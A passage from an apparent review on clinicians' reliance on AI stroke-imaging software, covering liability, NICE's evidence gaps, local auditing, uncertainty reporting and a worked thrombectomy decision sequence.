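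Blackman and Veerapen reply that the legal test is whether the decision process met the standard of care, and good decisions sometimes end badly. A doctor who weighed the output with the rest of the evidence can defend that process without knowing how the network works. Some writers they quote expect courts to want the software's training, validation and approval records more than an automatically generated explanation. Another argues that a doctor who follows a wrong prediction breaches the standard of care only if the reasons to depart from the prediction were sufficiently obvious to a professional.

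By that test, a neurologist who relied on the absence of an alert would be in a weak position if the angiogram plainly showed a clot, because any expert witness could point to it. With the 16% prediction, the guideline would provide the obvious reason to depart from the output. If the woman met the class 1 criteria for thrombectomy and the neurologist withheld it, the neurologist would have to explain why an unexplained number outweighed a recommendation of the strongest class. If the neurologist treated her despite the prediction, the guideline would support that decision. Doctors have less protection where the guideline is tentative, as with a clot in a large M2 branch.

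Lay people's judgments may push doctors towards accepting AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 American adults scenarios in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice gave doctors no similar protection. Participants were reacting to short written cases, not deciding trials, but hospital lawyers may well consider such reactions when advising clinicians about overriding AI.

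An injured patient may also sue the manufacturer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and will cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect if the patient shows that it is likely. Keeping a model opaque may therefore give its manufacturer less legal protection.

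Consent raises a smaller legal problem. One author reads the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights as requiring doctors to tell patients about a medical AI's essential functions, in terms they can understand. Blackman and Veerapen note that courts have yet to decide whether a general description of the AI's inputs, training data and performance would be enough. For an LVO alert, that description might take one sentence. In many emergencies, doctors could give it only after treatment, because the patient cannot speak and no relative has arrived.

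In December 2025, the American Heart Association addressed these questions for stroke in a scientific statement on "virtual stroke networks". *Creating Virtual Stroke Networks* (American Heart Association, 2025) describes these networks as using technology to bring specialist expertise to patients wherever they are. According to *Top Things to Know* (Leonard, 2025), the association's summary of the statement, the networks now depend on mobile and AI-enhanced imaging for transfer and triage decisions. The summary lists medicolegal, ethical and regulatory issues among the statement's subjects, but gives no rule on who is liable when an AI output is wrong.

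Stroke networks make that question harder, because several clinicians at different hospitals may receive the same output. If an alert fails to arrive, the emergency physician may be waiting for the neurologist to call while the neurologist is waiting for the alert. A court would have to decide which of them should have opened the angiogram.

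## What besides explanation helps clinicians rely on a model only when it is right?

The explanations that helped clinicians gave them something to check. A hospital can do the same without explaining the model's output, by giving its stroke team the source images, warnings about bad scans or a record of the software's past mistakes. Some of these measures take seconds during a stroke call, and others take staff time before or after it. Stroke researchers have tested few of them directly, so much of the support for them comes from other fields or from expert advice.

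### Showing the images beside the result

A neurologist who receives only the words "suspected LVO" (large vessel occlusion) has to accept or reject them, but if she also has the angiogram, she can examine the artery herself. In the closest test from stroke care, Nagaratnam, Mathieson and colleagues (2025, *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*) asked 21 clinicians from Britain's National Health Service to read the angiograms of 20 patients. Most of the clinicians were stroke consultants, and half of the patients had an LVO. Readers saw either the unmarked angiogram or the output of Brainomix software, which added a heat map of reduced vessel density, a score for collateral flow and the location of any clot it had detected.

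With the software, the readers' sensitivity rose from 82% to 94% and their specificity from 75% to 91%. The extra display didn't slow them down, as the median time per case fell from 135 seconds to 125. Readers could answer that they needed a second opinion, and they did so 42 times without the software and 18 times with it. The researchers counted those answers as wrong. When those answers were excluded, sensitivity still rose (from 88% to 98%), but the gain in specificity could be due to chance. The analysis that excludes them is fairer to careful readers, because asking a colleague about a doubtful scan is often the right decision.

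No group saw an alert without the images, so the study cannot show how much the display itself contributed. The researchers also chose only scans of adequate quality and told readers that any clot would be in the arteries at the front of the brain. Some of the researchers work for Brainomix.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses health technologies for the NHS, tells stroke centres to make sure that colleagues at other sites can review shared images. Compressed previews like those in some American alerts would not be enough for that.

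### Warnings about scan quality

Software can check a scan for head movement or badly timed contrast and warn the user before she reads the result. The Brainomix display, for instance, shows the phase of contrast flow in which the scanner took the images. Reading a warning takes seconds, and checking the contrast curves behind it takes perhaps a minute. Repeating the scan takes longer, but a team treating an M1 clot can often proceed without the perfusion volumes.

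The most basic warning a model can give clinicians is that its analysis failed. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) software* (2024) cites the only study NICE had found on technical failure, which reported a rate of 11%, and NICE's clinical experts thought the rate in practice could be higher. England's national stroke audit does not record these failures, and NICE estimates that adding them to the audit's core data could take up to two years. The audit also covers only confirmed strokes, so it would miss failures in patients who turned out to have something else. A hospital can act sooner by having the phone application show "analysis failed" and "no LVO flagged" as different messages. The case for this change rests on the failure rates rather than on a trial of the message.

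### Reporting uncertainty or giving no answer

Most alerts divide scans into flagged and unflagged at a single cutoff. A program could use two cutoffs and label everything between them "uncertain". Ha's study reported the accuracy of RAPID CTA, which compares vessel density between the two sides of the brain, at several cutoffs. Applying two of them to its 176 patients gives these approximate counts:

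| Density on the weaker side, as a share of the other | Possible label | Patients | Patients with an LVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Occlusion likely | 41 | 40 (98%) |
| 45% to 80% | Uncertain | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| 80% or more | No occlusion found | 105 | 5 (5%) |

Across the whole group, 30% of patients had an LVO, so a result in the middle band gives the neurologist almost no new information and is accurately labelled "uncertain". At the product's usual setting, a neurologist could not tell the near-certain alerts from the guesses. The 30 uncertain patients' scans need a careful human reading anyway, which would take a little over two minutes each at the NHS readers' pace.

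This approach works only for errors that the software scores as borderline. Five patients with an LVO still fall into the lowest band. Clinicians might also treat "uncertain" as a negative result, and the accuracy figures would not show this.

Software could report ischemic core volume with a range. Because programs differ in their estimates, "28 mL, plausibly 8 to 48" would show a team at once that the patient could fall on either side of a trial's limit.

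### Reading the scan before the output

A clinician who records her own reading first can compare it with the software's. If she was going to read the scan anyway, this adds only the ten seconds or so it takes to type "left M1, ASPECTS 8" into the team chat. The experimental support comes from Swaroop's puzzle experiments with members of the public, in which time pressure did less to make people follow bad advice if they had answered first.

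NICE's committee offers the expert advice that professionals should be cautious about changing their findings based on the software's output. This caution should not lead them to ignore correct alerts, since the software in Andersson's study caught occlusions that radiologists had missed. A sensible compromise is for the neurologist to recheck the images in response to the output, and to change her reading only if she then finds something there.

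Clinicians cannot read the angiogram before seeing the software's result if an alert reaches their phone before the images load, and delaying the alert would lose the minutes it saves. Hospitals could instead ask clinicians to record their own scores and volumes before seeing the software's. The alert would still start the phone calls at once, but the software's ASPECTS would stay hidden until the neurologist had entered her own. A resident who cannot yet read an angiogram gains little from recording a guess and should phone someone who can.

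### Training on the software's mistakes

Training does not delay treatment. The FDA's advice to learn what an LVO alert can miss is a minimum. Staff could also review scans that their own software got wrong, such as an M2 clot with well-filled branches beyond it or a large core reported 50 minutes after onset.

Studies of stroke software have usually trained users without testing whether the training helped. The NHS readers received written materials and a webinar, and the Houston staff had two days of training on site, but neither study compared trained with untrained clinicians. In Sweden, *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system* found that treatment was already faster during the learning period. Users evidently learned to work with the software quickly, but that is easier than learning to spot its errors.

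The practice cases should include model errors at roughly the rate staff will meet in their own work. A vendor's demonstration that shows only successes could build misplaced trust, which was the purpose of the run of correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch's mammography experiment. A set in which half the alerts are wrong would lead staff at a referral centre, where about four in five alerts may be correct, to trust the model too little.

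### Checking accuracy locally, before and after adoption

*Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (Jain, Goto and colleagues, 2025), a science advisory from the American Heart Association, covers cardiovascular and stroke care. The association's summary describes evaluation before deployment, during implementation and afterwards, with more rigour for riskier uses. In stroke, that would mean stricter checks on a core volume estimate that can lead to a patient being refused treatment than on an alert that prompts someone to open a scan.

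The American Heart Association (2025) cites a survey in which only 61% of hospitals using predictive AI had validated it on their own data before deployment, and fewer than half had tested it for bias. Practice varied most among smaller, rural and non-academic hospitals. The association advises health systems to keep monitoring their tools, because performance can drift as patients or practice change, and to decide in advance what drop in performance would lead them to retrain or retire a tool.

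Expert bodies agree that hospitals should validate and monitor AI models locally, but hospitals may lack the means. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends both in guidance written with the Coalition for Health AI, according to the American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. But Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he knew of no American health system "capable of doing the validation that's needed", according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a non-profit, says no off-the-shelf tools yet track performance continuously, so most organisations rely on manual audits. It advises them at least to specify how often they check, which figures the report must contain and what result triggers a formal review.

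To audit an LVO alert manually, an expert reads every angiogram from a chosen period, including the unflagged ones, and compares the readings with the software's results. A small hospital may have too few occlusions to measure sensitivity precisely. If it performs 50 angiograms a month and 10% show an LVO, it will have 30 occlusions after six months. If the software flagged 27 of them, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. With 90 of 100 flagged, the range narrows to between 83% and 94%, but collecting 100 occlusions takes 20 months. Hospitals that use the same product and have similar patients would do better to pool their audits.

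A local accuracy figure may describe an older version of the product. Nagaratnam and colleagues report that hospitals in the English evaluation ran version 10 or 11 of the Brainomix software and upgraded according to the company's policy. A local figure therefore needs a version number, and accuracy needs to be checked again after a major update.

### Telling clinicians how their cases turned out

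An audit gives the hospital an error rate, but a neurologist who responded to an alert may never learn whether it was right. A weekly list could show her the software's output, her own first reading and the final reading for each of her cases. The final reading is already in the radiology report or the images from the procedure, so compiling the list would mainly take a few minutes of someone's time per case. The evidence for doing this is indirect. Most of the intensive care staff in Rahman's interviews said that seeing how predictions turned out affected their trust, but interviews cannot show that feedback improves decisions.

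The list has to include occlusions that the software missed. If it covered only flagged cases, clinicians would learn about every false alert but none of the missed clots, and might come to think the software is overcautious when it is also missing patients.

In their guideline, Prabhakaran and colleagues give a class 1 recommendation that hospitals performing thrombectomy track treatment times, successful reperfusion and long-term outcomes. A hospital could add the software's output to the same records. Long-term outcomes are harder to track because many patients have no follow-up data. The English audit collects disability scores six months after a stroke, but only 22.6% of patients had them, too few for Nagaratnam's team to use.

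### What NICE asked for

NICE's current guidance lets the NHS use e-Stroke (from Brainomix), RapidAI and Viz while the companies gather more evidence. It restricts ten other products, including Aidoc's, to research. A professional must review every scan, and centres must keep their previous reporting procedures. The committee found no study meeting its criteria that measured how accurate the software is when a professional also reviews the scan, as the guidance requires.

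In January 2024, NICE listed four gaps and called the first three essential to any future approval:

| Gap | e-Stroke | RapidAI | Viz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the software help professionals identify patients suitable for treatment? | Limited evidence, studies under way | Limited evidence | No evidence |
| Does it change how many patients receive treatment? | Limited evidence, study under way | No evidence | No evidence |
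| Does it shorten the time to treatment? | Limited evidence, studies under way | Limited evidence | Suitable evidence |
| How often does it fail to analyse a scan, and why? | No evidence, one new study found | Limited evidence | Limited evidence |

For the first gap, NICE proposed that radiologists and treating physicians judge the same cases with each product and without software, choosing between no treatment, thrombolysis and thrombectomy. An expert panel working without software would set the reference answer. This design could also show how often readers follow a wrong output, and it doesn't need hospitals without software, which England no longer has. The study of 21 NHS readers was similar but smaller, with one product and 20 cases. Its readers recommended thrombectomy outright in 26% of cases with the software and 20% without.

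The English evaluation addresses the second gap for e-Stroke, but it did not solve the comparability problem NICE had raised. NICE also warned that faster reading may not lead to faster treatment if the delay lies elsewhere, and that readers may rely on the software more or less depending on their experience, which is hard to measure.

The plan gave the companies about three years, and NICE can withdraw the guidance if they don't report progress each year. NICE last reviewed the guidance in May 2024, when it added Viz to the permitted products, and has since renumbered it as HealthTech guidance 708. In August 2026, NICE still described software for stroke diagnosis as under evaluation.

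### A worked late-window call

Suppose the 71-year-old woman who cannot speak or move her right arm reaches the thrombectomy centre at ten past three, just over six hours after her husband last saw her well. The first hospital's angiogram showed a clot in the left M1. While nurses prepare the angiography suite, clinicians could work through the following sequence, which combines the measures above with the guideline's criteria. The sequence is an illustration, and no trial has tested it.

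1. **Examine the patient again.** Her NIHSS score was 16 at the first hospital. The guideline allows teams to consider taking a transferred patient straight to the suite without new brain scans, unless she has changed or the transfer was delayed, according to the American Heart Association's *AHA/ASA Early Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke 2026* (2026). She spent three hours at the first hospital, so the team repeats the CT and angiogram.
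2. **Read the scans with the software's results hidden.** The neurologist rules out bleeding, counts an ASPECTS of 8 and follows the left carotid artery up to the point in M1 where contrast stops. She types her findings into the team chat. This takes two or three minutes.
3. **Compare the scan with the patient.** A left M1 clot fits the lost speech and the weak right arm.
4. **Open the software's results, warnings first.** She checks that each analysis finished and that the contrast curves return close to their starting level, and only then looks at the alert, score and volumes. This takes about a minute.
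5. **Tell the neurointerventionalist what agrees and what does not.** If everything agrees, the procedure goes ahead.

Suppose the software reports a 74 mL core, but the plain CT shows little damage. The neurologist checks for a poorly chosen artery or cut-off curves, but she doesn't have to find the fault before treating, because the patient meets the class 1 criteria without a perfusion volume. The team treats the patient, tells her husband that the amount of damage is uncertain, and adds the case to the audit.

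Other conflicts call for different checks:

| Conflict | What to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The clot is visible, but the software raised no alert | Whether the analysis failed; whether the product covers that artery | Act on the angiogram |
| The software raised an alert, but contrast fills the artery | Severe narrowing; a clot further along | Keep the team ready until a second reader agrees, then stand down |
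| The software's ASPECTS is 5 and the neurologist's is 8 | The regions that lost points; an old infarct; a tilted head | Ask a second reader; at 71, a confirmed 5 could still qualify her |
| The software reports a tiny core, but the plain CT is dark | Whether the artery has partly reopened | Give the CT more weight and confirm that the clot is still there |
| The blocked artery does not match the symptoms | Older scans; the other hemisphere; causes other than stroke | Do not treat the clot as the cause until someone has explained the mismatch |

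If the conflict remains after a second reader has spent five minutes on it, the team should ask which mistake it could still correct. Preparing the angiography suite is easy to reverse, but refusing thrombectomy usually isn't, so a refusal should rest on a finding a clinician can point to on the scan or in the patient, never on the software's number alone. If the only doubt is whether M1 is still blocked, injecting contrast through the catheter will settle it, though the arterial puncture may turn out to have been unnecessary.

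Requiring the software and the clinician to agree is safer for some decisions than for others. In *CATalyze-AI*, the protocol encouraged neurologists to request a transfer when the software found a high probability of an LVO on the plain CT and they judged that the patient might benefit from thrombectomy. The manufacturer gives a sensitivity of 87.2% for that analysis. If neurologists recognized 90% of the same patients and the errors were independent, both would identify the LVO in about 78% of patients who have one. Missing the rest is acceptable for an early transfer if they still get the usual workup. Requiring agreement for thrombectomy itself would exclude more than a fifth of the patients who need it.

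The criteria behind the sequence may also change. In July 2026, Gonzalez, Prabhakaran and colleagues replied to a request to change how the guideline uses imaging to select patients for thrombectomy between 6 and 24 hours (*Response to Request for Modification of the 2026 AHA/ASA Acute Ischemic Stroke*). A hospital that writes such a protocol should date it and name the person who will check it against each guideline revision.
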